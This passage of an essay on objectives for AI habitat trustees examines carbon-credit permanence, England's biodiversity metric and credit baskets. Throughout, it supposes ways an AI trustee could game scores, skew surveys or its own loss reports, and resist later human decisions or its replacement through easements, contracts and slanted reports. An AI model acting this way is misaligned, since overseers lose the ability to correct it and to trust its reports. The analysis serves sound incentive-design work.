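Designers could build permanence into a trustee's objective by withholding credit until a gain has lasted, or by giving credit immediately and taking it back if the gain is later lost. They could also make the habitat's long-term condition the trustee's goal.

Withholding and liability can lead a trustee to different choices. Suppose the trustee values a point next year at 0.95 of a point today. A lasting restoration plan would earn 100 points. A fragile plan would earn 120, but the habitat would collapse after 40 years.

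| Rule | Lasting plan, value today | Fragile plan, value today |
|---|---|---|
| Credit at once, with no liability | 100 | 120 |
| Credit at once, taken back after a collapse | 100 | 105 |
| Credit withheld for 50 years | 8 | 0 |

Taking back all 120 points in year 40 lowers the trustee's score by only 15 points at today's value, so the fragile plan still scores higher. The designers could make the lasting plan score higher by raising the penalty above about 156 points. Withholding ranks the lasting plan first without a larger penalty, but it makes the reward for doing well very small.

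### Withholding credit until a gain has lasted

The best argument for withholding payment is that nobody has to recover money already paid. A funder can put an operator's fee in an account controlled by a third party and release part of it after 5, 10 and 20 years if independent surveys find that the habitat is still there. If the operator goes bankrupt in year 8, the remaining money is available to pay for repairs.

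Developers may replace a model within a year, so the model that planned an oak wood will probably be gone before anyone can score the wood at year 20. The score could go to its successor, but the successor did not choose the site or the trees. Withheld credit therefore works better as a payment to the organization that runs the trustee than as a reward for the trustee.

Training on late scores also has a drawback if the same model stays in place, because it restores the link between early steps and later rewards that MONA was designed to remove.

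A trustee could also game the waiting period by choosing habitats that survive easily. A hardy plantation is more likely to earn credit at year 20 than a wet meadow that a dry decade could kill. After the last payment, the operator has no further reason to look after either one.

### Liability for later losses

Liability lets funders pay for good work when it happens, which matters to operators and landowners who can't wait 20 years for income. It also gives a forest owner a reason to stay within felling limits in year 60, because the owner would have to replace any lost credits. A delayed fee would no longer provide that incentive once it was paid.

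However, someone has to be there to pay. A commenter in the California Air Resources Board's file describes developers who leave forest projects after 5 to 10 years, so that landowners have to deal with losses caused partly by the developers' optimistic forecasts. An AI company could also leave, by retiring a model or closing a product.

Companies also fail. Badgley and colleagues cite estimates that a company with the top credit rating has about a 20% chance of defaulting within 100 years, and one with a middling BBB rating has about a 60% chance. California sets aside at most 9% of a project's credits for such risks. A young AI company would probably be more likely to default than either, so a funder should require a deposit or an insurance policy before the trustee starts work. The contract should also pass the duty to whoever takes over the trustee, as California's rules do when land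 changes hands.

Penalizing the AI model itself is much less useful. The model owns nothing, and penalizing a new model for its predecessor's mistake teaches it little about restoration and might teach it to avoid reporting losses. The Lionshead loss was missing from the public total for five years, without any sign that the owner had hidden it. An AI trustee that wrote its own loss reports could cause such delays on purpose.

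Making trustees liable only for deliberate losses would leave another loophole. A trustee that wanted to get rid of an expensive wood could stop clearing dead branches and wait for lightning to start a fire. California's definition of an accident excludes negligence, but negligence would be difficult to prove decades later, especially if the trustee itself kept the maintenance records.

### Keeping a habitat in place as the goal

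A trustee with the goal of preserving a woodland habitat would not need anyone to hold money for decades or pursue a bankrupt company. It would keep defending the wood after the funders had lost interest, and against an official who wanted to sell it for a quick profit. Many people who want guardians for nature want this kind of loyalty. The loyalty might also survive a change of model if each successor received the same goal.

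But the trustee would have the same reason to resist good decisions. Suppose its goal is for a wood to be standing in 2126. In 2045 the people nearby decide to turn part of the wood back into marsh to protect a town from floods, or to replace the trustee with a better one. Either decision could make the wood less likely to survive, so a capable trustee would have a reason to prevent it, even if nobody had given it the goal of staying in charge.

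It could do this without breaking any law. A few Californian projects have recorded conservation easements, which legally restrict how all future owners can use the land. A trustee could arrange easements on every piece of land that people might later want to use differently, sign long contracts with heavy cancellation fees, or write reports that made each alternative look expensive. People bind their successors too, but a legislature can change a law. A trustee with this goal would have a reason to stop anyone from changing its objective. A weak trustee could do little to stop them, but the more capable it was, the more its designers would depend on people keeping the power to stop it.

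Preserving a fixed state can also harm the habitat. Detroit's wet prairie needs mowing or fire to remain a prairie, and a trustee that protected every plant would let it turn into forest. California's carbon rules create a milder version of this conflict. A forestry group asked the regulator to stop treating temporary drops in carbon as deliberate losses if they came from work such as cutting fuel breaks (strips of cleared land that slow a fire) and the trees would regrow within ten years. The regulator said the request was outside the scope of its 2026 amendments. Mason warns that managing land only for carbon makes it less resilient to fire. A trustee whose goal is never to let carbon fall might refuse to cut a fuel break and then lose the whole forest to fire.

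A better goal would allow for change. It could be, for example, a mix of young and old trees with regular small fires, instead of a fixed amount of carbon. But a mix that suits a forest in 2026 may be wrong for the warmer climate of 2076, so the goal should expire after perhaps ten years unless people renew it. The trustee would still have a reason to influence the renewal, so someone else should choose the ecologists who advise on it. If people want to protect the land for longer, they can use an easement held by a land trust and leave that commitment out of the trustee's objective.

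## Like-for-like and irreplaceability rules: England's biodiversity metric

An easement can protect a wood for a century, but it doesn't determine what can compensate for cutting one down. Carbon markets credit plantations and old forests alike, whereas England assigns habitats different values and restricts which habitats can replace others. Since February 2024, a legal requirement called biodiversity net gain has obliged most new developments to increase biodiversity by at least 10% and maintain the gain for 30 years. Developers can create or improve habitat on their own site, pay a landowner to do so elsewhere or, as a last resort, buy credits from the government. A formula called the statutory biodiversity metric determines whether a development has achieved the required gain.

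### Scoring a field

The metric converts each patch of habitat into units. Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023), which England's environment department put before Parliament, gives the formula for new habitat:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × location × difficulty × delay × distance

| Factor | What it stands for | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Size of the patch | Hectares |
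| Distinctiveness | How rare and rich in species this type of habitat is | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| Condition | The state of this particular patch | 1 (poor) to 3 (good), or 0 for surfaces such as tarmac |
| Location | Whether the new habitat fits the local plan for nature | 1 to 1.15 |
| Difficulty | The risk that the habitat fails to establish | 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0.1 |
| Delay | Years until the habitat reaches its target condition, discounted at 3.5% a year | 0.965 after one year, 0.70 after ten, 0.32 after more than 30 |
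| Distance | How far the new habitat is from the damage | 1, 0.75 or 0.5 |

For habitat already on the development site, only the first four factors count. Hedgerows and rivers have their own units, based on length, and developers may not exchange one kind of unit for another.

Suppose a developer buys a 10-hectare wheat field. Cereal crops have a distinctiveness of 2 and a fixed condition score of 1, so the field is worth 20 units, and the developer needs 22 for a 10% gain. "Other neutral grassland," a broad category of fairly ordinary meadow, has a distinctiveness of 4. Each new hectare is worth 4 × 2 × 1 × 0.837 = 6.7 units, where the 2 is for moderate condition, the 1 is for being easy to create, and the 0.837 is for the five years it takes to reach that condition. The developer therefore needs only 3.3 hectares of grassland and can cover the other 6.7 with houses and roads.

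If the houses take up the whole field, the developer must gain 22 units elsewhere. Converting another wheat field to the same grassland adds 4.7 units per hectare, before any discount for distance. The developer would need to convert 4.7 hectares in the same district, 6.2 in a neighboring one or 9.4 farther away.

### Which habitats may replace which

With the formula alone, a developer could replace a heath with enough ordinary grassland to match its score. Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), last updated in June 2026, therefore sets trading rules for each band of distinctiveness:

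| Habitat lost | What may replace it |
|---|---|
| Low, such as wheat | Any habitat in the same band or a higher one |
| Medium, such as ordinary meadow | A medium habitat of the same broad type, or anything in a higher band |
| High, such as heathland | The same habitat |
| Very high, such as traditional hay meadow | The same habitat if possible, otherwise another very high or high one, by agreement with the planning authority |

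The rule for the rarest habitats is looser than the rule for the band below, presumably because matching replacements are hardest to find. The trading rules apply only up to the value of what was lost, so the extra 10% can be any habitat measured in the same kind of unit. In exceptional cases, such as restoring the bends of a straightened river, the authority may let a developer depart from the rules.

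The metric leaves out irreplaceable habitats, such as ancient woodland and veteran trees, which people could recreate only with great difficulty or over a very long time, so no number of units can make up for losing one. Under planning policy, developers are supposed to avoid damaging these habitats, but the damage is not banned. If a project goes ahead anyway, the developer and the planning authority agree on compensation case by case instead of using the formula.

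### Why the metric protects old heaths but discourages new ones

The discounts for difficulty and delay have a large effect on what a landowner would choose to create. For one hectare of former wheat field, with no bonus for location and no discount for distance, the formula gives these values:

| Habitat, in good condition where it is new | Before discounts | Difficulty | Delay | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
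| Wheat, left as it is | 2 | none | none | 2.0 |
| Other neutral grassland | 12 | 1 | 0.700 | 8.4 |
| Lowland hay meadow | 24 | 0.33 | 0.586 | 4.6 |
| Lowland chalk or limestone grassland | 18 | 0.33 | 0.490 | 2.9 |
| Lowland heathland | 18 | 0.33 | 0.320 | 1.9 |

A hectare of existing heath in good condition counts for 18 units and a new one for 1.9, so a developer who destroys one hectare has to create about 9.5 hectares. Defra's *The statutory biodiversity metric* (2024) defends the metric on the ground that this gives developers a strong reason to build elsewhere. The evidence supports this defense, since developers in the early studies mostly built on cropland and poor pasture.

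The same discounts make new heath worth fewer units than the wheat it replaces. *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats of national importance* (Miles, Duffus and colleagues, 2025) calculated the value of 131 possible changes from a wheat field, covering 46 habitats in different conditions. Of these changes, 54 lost units, and 49 of those would have gained units without the discounts for difficulty and delay. Changes to grassland and scrub usually gained units, while changes to woodland and wetland often did not. Landowners can reduce the delay discount by starting work before they sell units, but a five-year head start turned only 55.5% of the losing changes into gains.

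Miles and colleagues had no data on prices or costs, so they could not say which changes make the most money. A developer who destroys heath must buy heathland units, and might pay a lot for them. But if the metric keeps developers off heaths, few will need those units. Early market results fit the calculation, since "other neutral grassland" makes up almost half of the area that landowners have committed to sites that sell units.

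One proposed remedy is to relax the difficulty discount where the soil is suitable. New chalk grassland there would earn 8.8 units per hectare, up from 2.9 and slightly more than ordinary meadow. This would help an honest landowner, but it would also triple the reward for declaring soil suitable, so an AI trustee with this objective should not test the soil itself.

### Smaller, better patches on paper

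*New Study Assesses the Impacts of Biodiversity Net Gain in England*, a summary by CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, describes a study of a year's planning applications in six English councils that adopted net gain before it became law. The area of non-urban habitat fell by 34%, and developers generally promised smaller areas of better habitat in return. The largest category of new habitat was "other neutral grassland" in moderate condition, as in the wheat field example.

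Without the policy, developers would presumably have built on much of the same land and promised less, so the 34% does not measure losses caused by the policy. Whether the exchange was good for wildlife depends on whether the promised habitats appear. Developers planned 95% of the gains on their own sites, where checks are weaker. All off-site gains require a legal agreement and an entry in a public register, but only significant on-site gains do (Duffus, 2025, *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview*). Buyers had taken less than 2% of the registered off-site land by June 2025.

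It is also uncertain what was on the sites to begin with. In the early study, grassland experts who checked developers' reports agreed with the findings only 34% of the time. *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets* (2025) combined simulations with an online test of 155 ecologists, who were better at recognizing poor condition than good. In some scenarios, differences between assessments were enough to show a 10% gain where nothing had changed.

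A small error is enough to do this. Ten hectares of ordinary meadow in moderate condition are worth 80 units. If the first surveyor records two of those hectares as poor, the baseline falls to 72, and a later surveyor who scores the unchanged meadow correctly will report a gain of 11%. Honest errors can raise or lower the score, but a trustee that could choose its surveyors would prefer a harsh one before the work and a generous one after it.

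Even a correct score gives little information about animals. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* compared units with species records at 24 sites. Units correlated with most of the plant measures, and each extra unit was associated with about 1% more plant species, but units did not correlate with any of the bird or butterfly measures. The sample was small, and the habitats with more units may still matter to other animals, but a trustee for a bird species would need more than this metric.

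In September 2025, the Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* warned that new habitats could be smaller, less diverse and in worse condition than the ones they replace. It called this a risk for future evaluations to examine, not an established result. When Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* came out in May 2026, developers had finished too few projects to judge the policy's effect on wildlife. The evaluation drew on a survey, 14 focus groups and 30 interviews. It found that the procedures worked and that developers were considering nature earlier in their planning, which is a real achievement for a policy about two years old. Participants also thought the policy improved on what came before, but this is weaker evidence because many of them worked with it.

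### Fewer sites under the rules

The government decided in April 2026 to exempt most sites of 0.2 hectares or less. Defra's *Government response and summary of responses* (2026) estimated that this would exempt about half of the residential permissions previously covered, but only about 12% of the habitat value that developers had to compensate for. The exemption doesn't apply if the development affects a priority habitat, which is a habitat the government has listed for conservation. There is a reasonable case for the change, because small builders had faced the highest costs relative to the size of their projects.

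The exemption took effect on August 6, according to FarmingUK's *Smaller farm buildings to escape mandatory BNG assessments* (2026). Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026), a campaign group's analysis of 505 developers' plans, likewise found that the exemption covered about half of the sites. In the October budget, the government added an exemption for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. The bird charity RSPB objected in *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) that such land can be very rich in wildlife. A former oil refinery at Canvey Wick, for example, has 3,200 species. The RSPB also reported that about 86% of planning applications in the first year had claimed an exemption. More than half of those claims used the exemption for developments with little effect on habitat, which developers declare for themselves.

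The April decisions would also loosen the matching rules. Derelict industrial land can develop open mosaic habitat, a valuable patchwork of bare ground, flowers and scrub. If nobody has matching units for sale, the government intends to let developers replace this habitat with a different patchwork that has similar ecological benefits. It also plans to measure distance by 48 large areas instead of 337 planning districts, so that developers can buy units from farther away without the units counting for less.

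### New South Wales: nobody to sell the matching credit

New South Wales, Australia, has had an offset scheme with finer categories since 2017. A developer who clears native vegetation must obtain credits for a closely matching type of vegetation, and for certain threatened species the credits must come from the same species. With so many categories, a developer may find that nobody sells the right credit.

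The scheme offers two main ways around this problem. A developer who has taken reasonable steps to find matching credits can use less similar ones. Credits for one threatened animal can then make up for harm to another, as long as the first is at least as endangered as the second. The developer can also pay into a fund run by a public trust, which takes over the duty to find an offset, so construction can go ahead before anyone has secured the replacement habitat. In *Effectiveness of the Biodiversity Offsets Scheme* (2022), the state's Audit Office found that credits were in short supply and poorly matched to demand, and warned that the scheme's gains might not make up for the losses.

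The fund allows payment in place of a matching habitat. An AI trustee would compare that payment with the cost of a true match and choose the cheaper option. If it first had to show that it had looked for matching credits, it could easily search thoroughly where it expected to find none. A stricter design would delay the damage until the matching habitat exists. That could stop useful projects for years, but the party that wants to do the damage would then have to deal with the shortage.

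New South Wales also has a version of an irreplaceability rule. Authorities must refuse ordinary developments likely to cause serious and irreversible harm to biodiversity. But for projects the state classes as significant, such as large mines, the decision-maker only has to take the harm into account, so the exception covers many of the projects that could do the most damage.

### What a ban does to the search

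Banning trades protects a habitat more reliably than assigning it a high value. Suppose a trustee's objective assigns 1,000 points to a peat bog and 2 to each hectare of new woodland. The trustee gains by destroying the bog whenever this lets it plant more than 500 hectares, and the more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one that does. If a rule instead excludes every plan that drains, plants or digs up a listed bog, no amount of woodland can make such a plan acceptable. The best reason to use irreplaceability rules for AI trustees is that the protection doesn't weaken as the trustee compares more plans.

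A trustee searching for the best site the rule allows will tend to choose borderline or misclassified land. Suppose a region has 500 bogs and surveyors have mistakenly recorded 1% of them as wet grassland. A planner who chooses land for other reasons will seldom pick one of those five. A trustee that wants cheap, wet land for trees and checks the whole map may pick all five, because they are the only bogs where the rule allows planting. The 1% error could then cause every loss of bog. The trustee should therefore have no part in classifying land, and someone should visit each chosen site before work begins, even if the map is usually right.

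A developer who lets a meadow deteriorate before the survey has less to replace. To prevent this, English law sets the baseline at a site's value before the damage if someone has degraded it without planning permission since January 30, 2020. If trees have gone and no evidence remains of what they were, the Defra guide requires the developer to compensate as if for a high-distinctiveness woodland, and the metric scores it as having been in good condition. This rule would also work well for a trustee that keeps its own records, because losing the evidence would never improve its score.

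The location bonus has a less obvious loophole. Once an area has a published nature plan, existing habitat gets a location factor of 1, while new or improved habitat that fits the plan gets 1.15. When a developer improves a patch, the formula applies the bonus to the patch's whole value, including the value it had before. A meadow worth 80 units gains 12 units from the change of factor alone if the developer makes any qualifying improvement. The bonus is meant to steer work to useful places, and human developers may seldom exploit it this way. A capable optimizer would look for large patches that already score well and make the smallest qualifying improvement to each.

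A list also protects only the habitats it names. Traditional hay meadows have the metric's highest distinctiveness score, but the 2023 version does not class them as irreplaceable, so their loss can still be negotiated. The 0.2-hectare threshold creates a similar gap, because an optimizer planning for a builder could divide one site into several exempt ones unless the authority counted them together.

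### When a tiny risk outweighs everything else

Making a rule absolute can also cause the opposite failure. Suppose designers tell a trustee to minimize the risk to a listed bog first and consider everything else only to break ties. One plan would restore 5,000 hectares of wetland but has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire that reaches the bog. If doing nothing carries a slightly lower risk of fire reaching the bog, the trustee must reject the plan. If it could reduce the risk further by spending its whole budget on fire patrols, it would have to do that instead.

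A natural repair is to forbid only plans with a risk above some threshold, say 1%, but such a rule can permit each of two actions while forbidding the combination. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed this out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). For example, a trustee could carry out 100 separate projects, each with an independent 0.9% chance of ruining the bog. Every project would pass, but together they would have about a 60% chance of ruining it.

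A total risk allowance for each site addresses the problem of splitting a large risk across many small projects. If the trustee may impose no more than a 1% risk on the bog over ten years, each project uses up part of that allowance. Someone other than the trustee has to estimate the risks, since a low estimate would allow more projects. The estimates will be rough. People who consider the bog beyond price may also dislike accepting any chance of losing it, though they already do so when they allow a road or a campfire nearby.

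The rule can also apply to actions instead of outcomes. "Do not drain, plant or dig up this bog" lets the trustee work elsewhere without proving that every remote risk is zero. But the trustee could still drain the next field, which may dry out the bog. Combining a short list of forbidden actions with a risk allowance for indirect harm would cover more than either does alone.

### Penalties for harm that nobody listed

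AI researchers have tried to discourage irreversible damage without listing everything worth protecting. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had an agent lose points for closing off future possibilities. Their measure compares the present situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing:

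penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s))

Here a state is a complete description of how things could be, and R is how easily the agent could reach state s from its starting point. In one version, R is smaller the longer it would take to reach s. If R shrank by 3.5% a year, a destroyed heath that needed 30 years to return would have an R of about 0.34, almost the same as England's discount for a 30-year delay. A bog that could never return would have an R of 0.

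The choice of baseline changed the agent's behaviour. In one small test world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. With a baseline in which the agent did nothing from the start, it rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. This lowered its penalty because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues called this "offsetting." They avoided it by using a new baseline at every step, based on what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. A trustee with the wrong baseline could likewise save a wood from disease and then let it die.

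Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with a set of extra goals, which could be random. The penalty grows with

|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

added up over the extra goals, where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still achieve goal i. The agent loses points for becoming less able to pursue these goals, and also for becoming more able, which discourages it from gathering power. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to do many arbitrary things will also preserve much of what people care about.

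Both methods worked in simple grid worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested the second method in SafeLife, a much larger simulation in which patterns grow and spread. The agent needed only one random extra goal to avoid many side effects while still completing its task. This is encouraging for a method that doesn't use a list, although SafeLife's patterns, unlike ecosystems, follow a few known rules.

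Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that an agent could get around these penalties by keeping its own abilities close to the baseline and building a second agent to pursue its main goal. The penalty would then miss most of the damage. An AI trustee can hire contractors instead of building a second agent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that designers still have to choose the baseline, the measure of change and the size of the penalty, and that poor choices can produce new bad behavior.

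For ecosystems, the hardest of these choices is how to measure change. Felling a tree is irreversible, and so is letting a prairie burn, even though the prairie needs fire. A penalty that treats all states equally cannot distinguish these losses from the loss of an orchid's last colony. To give the orchid more weight, someone has to decide that it matters, which is much of the work of making a list. The penalty may be more useful for finding gaps in the list. If a trustee's model predicts that a plan would permanently remove something, an ecologist can check whether it belongs on the list before the plan goes ahead.

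## Many indicators instead of one: biodiversity credits built on a basket of measures

A trustee can't tell from a list of protected habitats whether the rest of an ecosystem is improving. England's single habitat score doesn't show this either, at least for birds and butterflies. Newer biodiversity credits, which companies buy voluntarily, combine several field measurements into one figure. Plan Vivo's *Methodology and Data Protocol* (2026), one certifier's rulebook, explains that if a scheme tracks only a few aspects of nature, projects can gain by improving those and neglecting the others. A eucalyptus plantation that scored well on canopy cover, for example, would probably score badly on counts of native plants and beetles.

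### How the Wallacea Trust defines a credit

The Wallacea Trust, a British charity, maintains a free biodiversity credit method meant for any habitat. The IUCN UK Peatland Programme (2025) linked to version 3 in April 2025. The method borrows an idea from the consumer price index. Countries can compare inflation rates even though they track the prices of different goods, so projects on a reef and a peat bog might use different measures and still compare percentage gains. The analogy is imperfect because statisticians weight goods by what households spend, and nothing similar shows how much weight to give a beetle relative to a bird.

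The calculation goes as follows, according to rePLANET's *How Does The Wallacea Trust Methodology Calculate Biodiversity Uplift?*, an explainer from a company that develops projects with the method:

1. The project chooses at least five measures, usually four groups of species and one feature of the habitat's structure, such as canopy cover.
2. For each group, surveyors give every species an abundance score from 1 to 5 and a conservation value from 1 (least concern) to 5 (critically endangered). They multiply the two and add up the results.
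3. For structure, they divide the gap between the site and a healthier reference site into five ranks. The project starts at rank 1, and its value is the rank times 100.
4. Every five years they repeat the survey at the same places and calculate the percentage change in each measure.
5. The median change, which is the middle one of the five, times the number of hectares gives the units of gain.

A 100-hectare site with a median gain of 12% would therefore earn 1,200 units. After deductions for damage displaced elsewhere and for an insurance buffer, the project can sell the rest as credits.

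Gains can mask losses within a single measure. A critically endangered bird with the lowest abundance score adds 5 points, and five common species with the same score together add 5 as well. A site could therefore lose the rare bird, gain five common ones and show no change. The ranks for structure create another loophole, because moving from rank 1 to rank 2 counts as a 100% gain even if canopy cover has only just crossed the threshold. A trustee that knew the thresholds could plant just enough trees to cross them.

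### Who chooses the measures

The project proposes its own basket to suit the site. The Biodiversity Futures Initiative, a nonprofit run by biodiversity researchers, can review the basket before work starts, and the project must then keep the same measures throughout. The initiative also checks claimed gains against the raw data, but it cannot issue credits. rePLANET's *Nature Gets Its Currency* (2026) presents this separation of reviewing from issuing as a way to avoid the conflicts of interest seen in carbon markets. The separation should help, although Gujarat's experience suggests that who picks and pays the reviewer also matters.

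Letting projects choose their measures makes sense ecologically, since a peat bog and an oak wood need different ones. But it also lets projects choose measures they expect to rise. Suppose a site has 20 plausible measures, and their changes over five years will be normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A trustee that could predict these changes would choose the five that will rise most. The median of those five is the third-highest of the 20, about +11% on average, so a site with no overall improvement would earn about 11 units per hectare. A human developer can do the same, but with less accurate predictions. Reviewers could prevent this by choosing the basket themselves or drawing it at random from a list of suitable measures.

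Two British carbon standards, the Woodland Carbon Code and the Peatland Code, chose the Wallacea method as the basis for their biodiversity credits. According to the IUCN UK Peatland Programme's *Biodiversity Crediting for Woodlands, Peatlands, and Other Ecosystems* (2025), the alternatives required too little data, differed too much from carbon-market practice or belonged to rival standards. After tests at three sites, the codes' boards postponed formal adoption in March 2025 and asked for more funding, consultation and work on data gaps. The IUCN UK Peatland Programme's *Biodiversity Crediting Roadmap to Completion* (2026) still treats the method as the most suitable for the codes because it is open-source and has a good international reputation.

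The method's supporters also cite a review funded by the EU's LIFE program, which started with 91 methods and ranked this one first. rePLANET, whose chief executive was the method's original author, stresses that the method measures species directly, while some other methods estimate gains from reduced threats or from a single species. Direct measurement is an advantage over England's score. But the strengths the company lists from the review, such as cost, flexibility and range of habitats, do not include resistance to gaming.

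### Where a basket can mislead

*What is a unit of nature?* (Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2024) examined a range of biodiversity credit methods and argued that a basket of measures still has the problem of reducing nature to one number. Someone has to choose the measures, put them on a common scale and decide how to combine them. With a mean, median or sum, a rise in the number of species can offset, in the combined score, the decline of a species that people especially want to protect.

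Many methods express each measure as a share of a target, such as the number of species in a pristine habitat. If the target is 30 species, an increase from 15 to 18 raises the measure from 0.50 to 0.60. If the target is 20, the same increase raises it from 0.75 to 0.90. A project can therefore get more credit for the same work by arguing for a lower target.

Plan Vivo avoids targets and compares each site only with its own past. This removes one opportunity for gaming but makes the first survey more important, because a careless baseline makes later gains look larger. Surveyors also tend to find more species when they put in more effort. The IUCN UK Peatland Programme's *Reference site and biodiversity quantification method* (2026) describes how the Wallacea method corrects for unequal effort at the project and reference sites by dropping samples at random until the effort matches. The same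 correction would be useful when comparing surveys from different years, especially if a trustee decided how long surveyors spent in the field.

Wauchope and colleagues also warn of "commodifying noise," or selling credits for measurement errors and natural fluctuations. Suppose nothing changes at a site, but each of five measures has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The median will then have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. A scheme that issued credits for every rise and deducted none for falls would issue an average of about two credits per hectare for no improvement.

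Even a real gain in biodiversity may have happened without the project. Nearly all the restoration methods in the review assumed that a site would otherwise have stayed as it was, although abandoned land often recovers by itself. A trustee could therefore earn credits by enrolling land that was already recovering. Wauchope and colleagues conclude that companies should use such credits only to support conservation, and never to offset damage elsewhere.

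### Median, mean and minimum

The plan a trustee prefers can depend on the rule used to combine measures. The table shows invented percentage changes in a wood under three plans. The last row repeats the first plan with a faulty beetle trap.

| Plan | Canopy | Plants | Birds | Butterflies | Beetles | Median | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced restoration | +11 | +12 | +8 | +10 | +9 | +10 | +10 | +8 |
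| Dense shade and insecticide | +25 | +22 | +20 | −80 | −90 | +20 | −21 | −90 |
| Fast-growing plantation | +150 | −10 | −15 | −20 | −5 | −10 | +20 | −20 |
| Balanced restoration, faulty trap | +11 | +12 | +8 | +10 | −60 | +10 | −4 | −60 |

The plan that nearly wipes out the butterflies and beetles scores highest on the median, and it would score the same if both disappeared. The plantation scores highest on the mean, because one easy gain outweighs four losses. Balanced restoration scores highest on the minimum, because a gain in one measure can't make up for a loss in another. But if the beetle trap fails, balanced restoration falls below the plantation on the minimum. The fault doesn't affect the median, which is a good reason to use the median with noisy field data.

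Adding measures doesn't solve either problem. With nine measures, any four can collapse without the median collapsing. The minimum tends to fall as the basket grows, because a larger basket is more likely to contain a very bad reading. With the same random errors as before and no real change, the lowest of five measures averages −12%, and the lowest of 20 averages −19%.

A better rule for a trustee would combine the median with a floor. The trustee would get no credit if any measure fell by 20% or more and a second, independent survey confirmed the fall. Both harmful plans in the table would then get no credit. Random error alone has an 11% chance of pushing at least one of five measures past the floor, but only about a 0.3% chance of pushing the same measure past it in both surveys. The floor should be set from the original baseline, or the trustee could let butterflies fall by 19% in every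 period without crossing it. Wauchope and colleagues think rules about which losses may offset which gains are probably too complex for credit schemes, but a single floor seems simple enough.

Plan Vivo instead adds up the changes in five measures. A 10% rise in each earns 50 certificates per hectare, compared with 10 units under the Wallacea method, so a "1% gain" means different things in the two schemes.

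Because the sum adds year-to-year percentage changes, it has a loophole that a capable optimizer could find from the formula alone. If the number of species falls from 100 to 80 and then returns to 100, the changes are −20% and +25%. They add up to +5%, worth five certificates per hectare, although the site is back where it started. Plan Vivo counts only changes that a later statistical check confirms, but these changes would be real, so the check could confirm them. There is no sign that anyone has exploited this loophole, and comparing each year directly with the baseline would close it.

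### Work that nobody measures

All of these rules concern things that somebody measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained what happens to everything else. Suppose a warden divides the week between counting orchids and talking to neighbors, and an hour of either is equally tiring. The reserve can measure only the orchid counts, so it pays

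pay = fixed wage + bonus × orchids counted

Any bonus for orchids makes an hour on them pay more than an hour with neighbors, so a warden who cares only about pay and effort stops visiting the neighbors. If the reserve needs both jobs done, it may do best with no bonus, provided the warden will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. It could also give the two jobs to different people and pay a bonus only for the orchid work.

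Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a stronger result for an AI that keeps optimizing. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, each has a lowest possible level, and all of them draw on shared resources, so the AI eventually can't raise one without lowering another. If the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest level, because otherwise the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score.

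Suppose a trustee has 100 days of labor to divide among birds, plants, soil and pond life, and the value of each is the square root of the days it receives.

| Attributes in the objective | Days for each of them | Days for each of the others | True value of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 25 | none left out | 20.0 |
| Three | 33 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Two | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |
| One | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

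More indicators help here, but attributes left out of the basket still get nothing. The loss is small only because the value of a neglected attribute cannot fall below zero. A second theorem shows that, under conditions such as diminishing returns, the total value can fall below any given level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. Optimizing for a basket that omitted soil could therefore do great damage if the soil washed away.

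Ecosystems don't always fit these assumptions. On badly degraded land, native trees may help birds, beetles and soil at once, so at first there is little conflict between measured and unmeasured attributes. In one of the paper's examples, true value also rises for a while before it falls. A trustee could therefore do excellent work in its early years, then start to harm whatever the basket omits once the easy gains run out.

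Including the wrong measure can also be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can earn a large reward but must then wait a long time to earn another. If its objective also gives it a twentieth of that reward for each step spent at a useful halfway point, it does best by staying there forever. A trustee that earned points for nest boxes as well as fledglings might likewise keep putting up boxes. Nest boxes are a means of getting more birds, so they belong in the work plan rather than the basket.

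### Changing the objective as the ecosystem changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if the AI keeps every attribute missing from the score exactly as it was, any rise in a suitably designed score is a real gain. But the AI would then have to avoid affecting a long and partly unknown list of things, which is as hard in ecosystems as applying the side-effect penalties discussed earlier.

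The other change is for people to update the objective regularly. This isn't enough alone, because an AI could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first update, and the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI lowers an attribute missing from its objective only to raise one included in it. At each update, people choose the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. For a small enough step, a higher score means higher true value, and people can update the objective again before further changes reduce that value. Together, the two changes lead to the best possible state.

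If the trustee in the example spends 50 days each on birds and plants in a year, the fiftieth day on birds adds only 0.07 points of true value. The first day on soil would add a full point, so soil should enter the objective next. But people can only discover this by surveying things outside the objective, so the survey should be broader than the basket, and the trustee shouldn't be able to change much between surveys.

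### Measures that share the same mistakes

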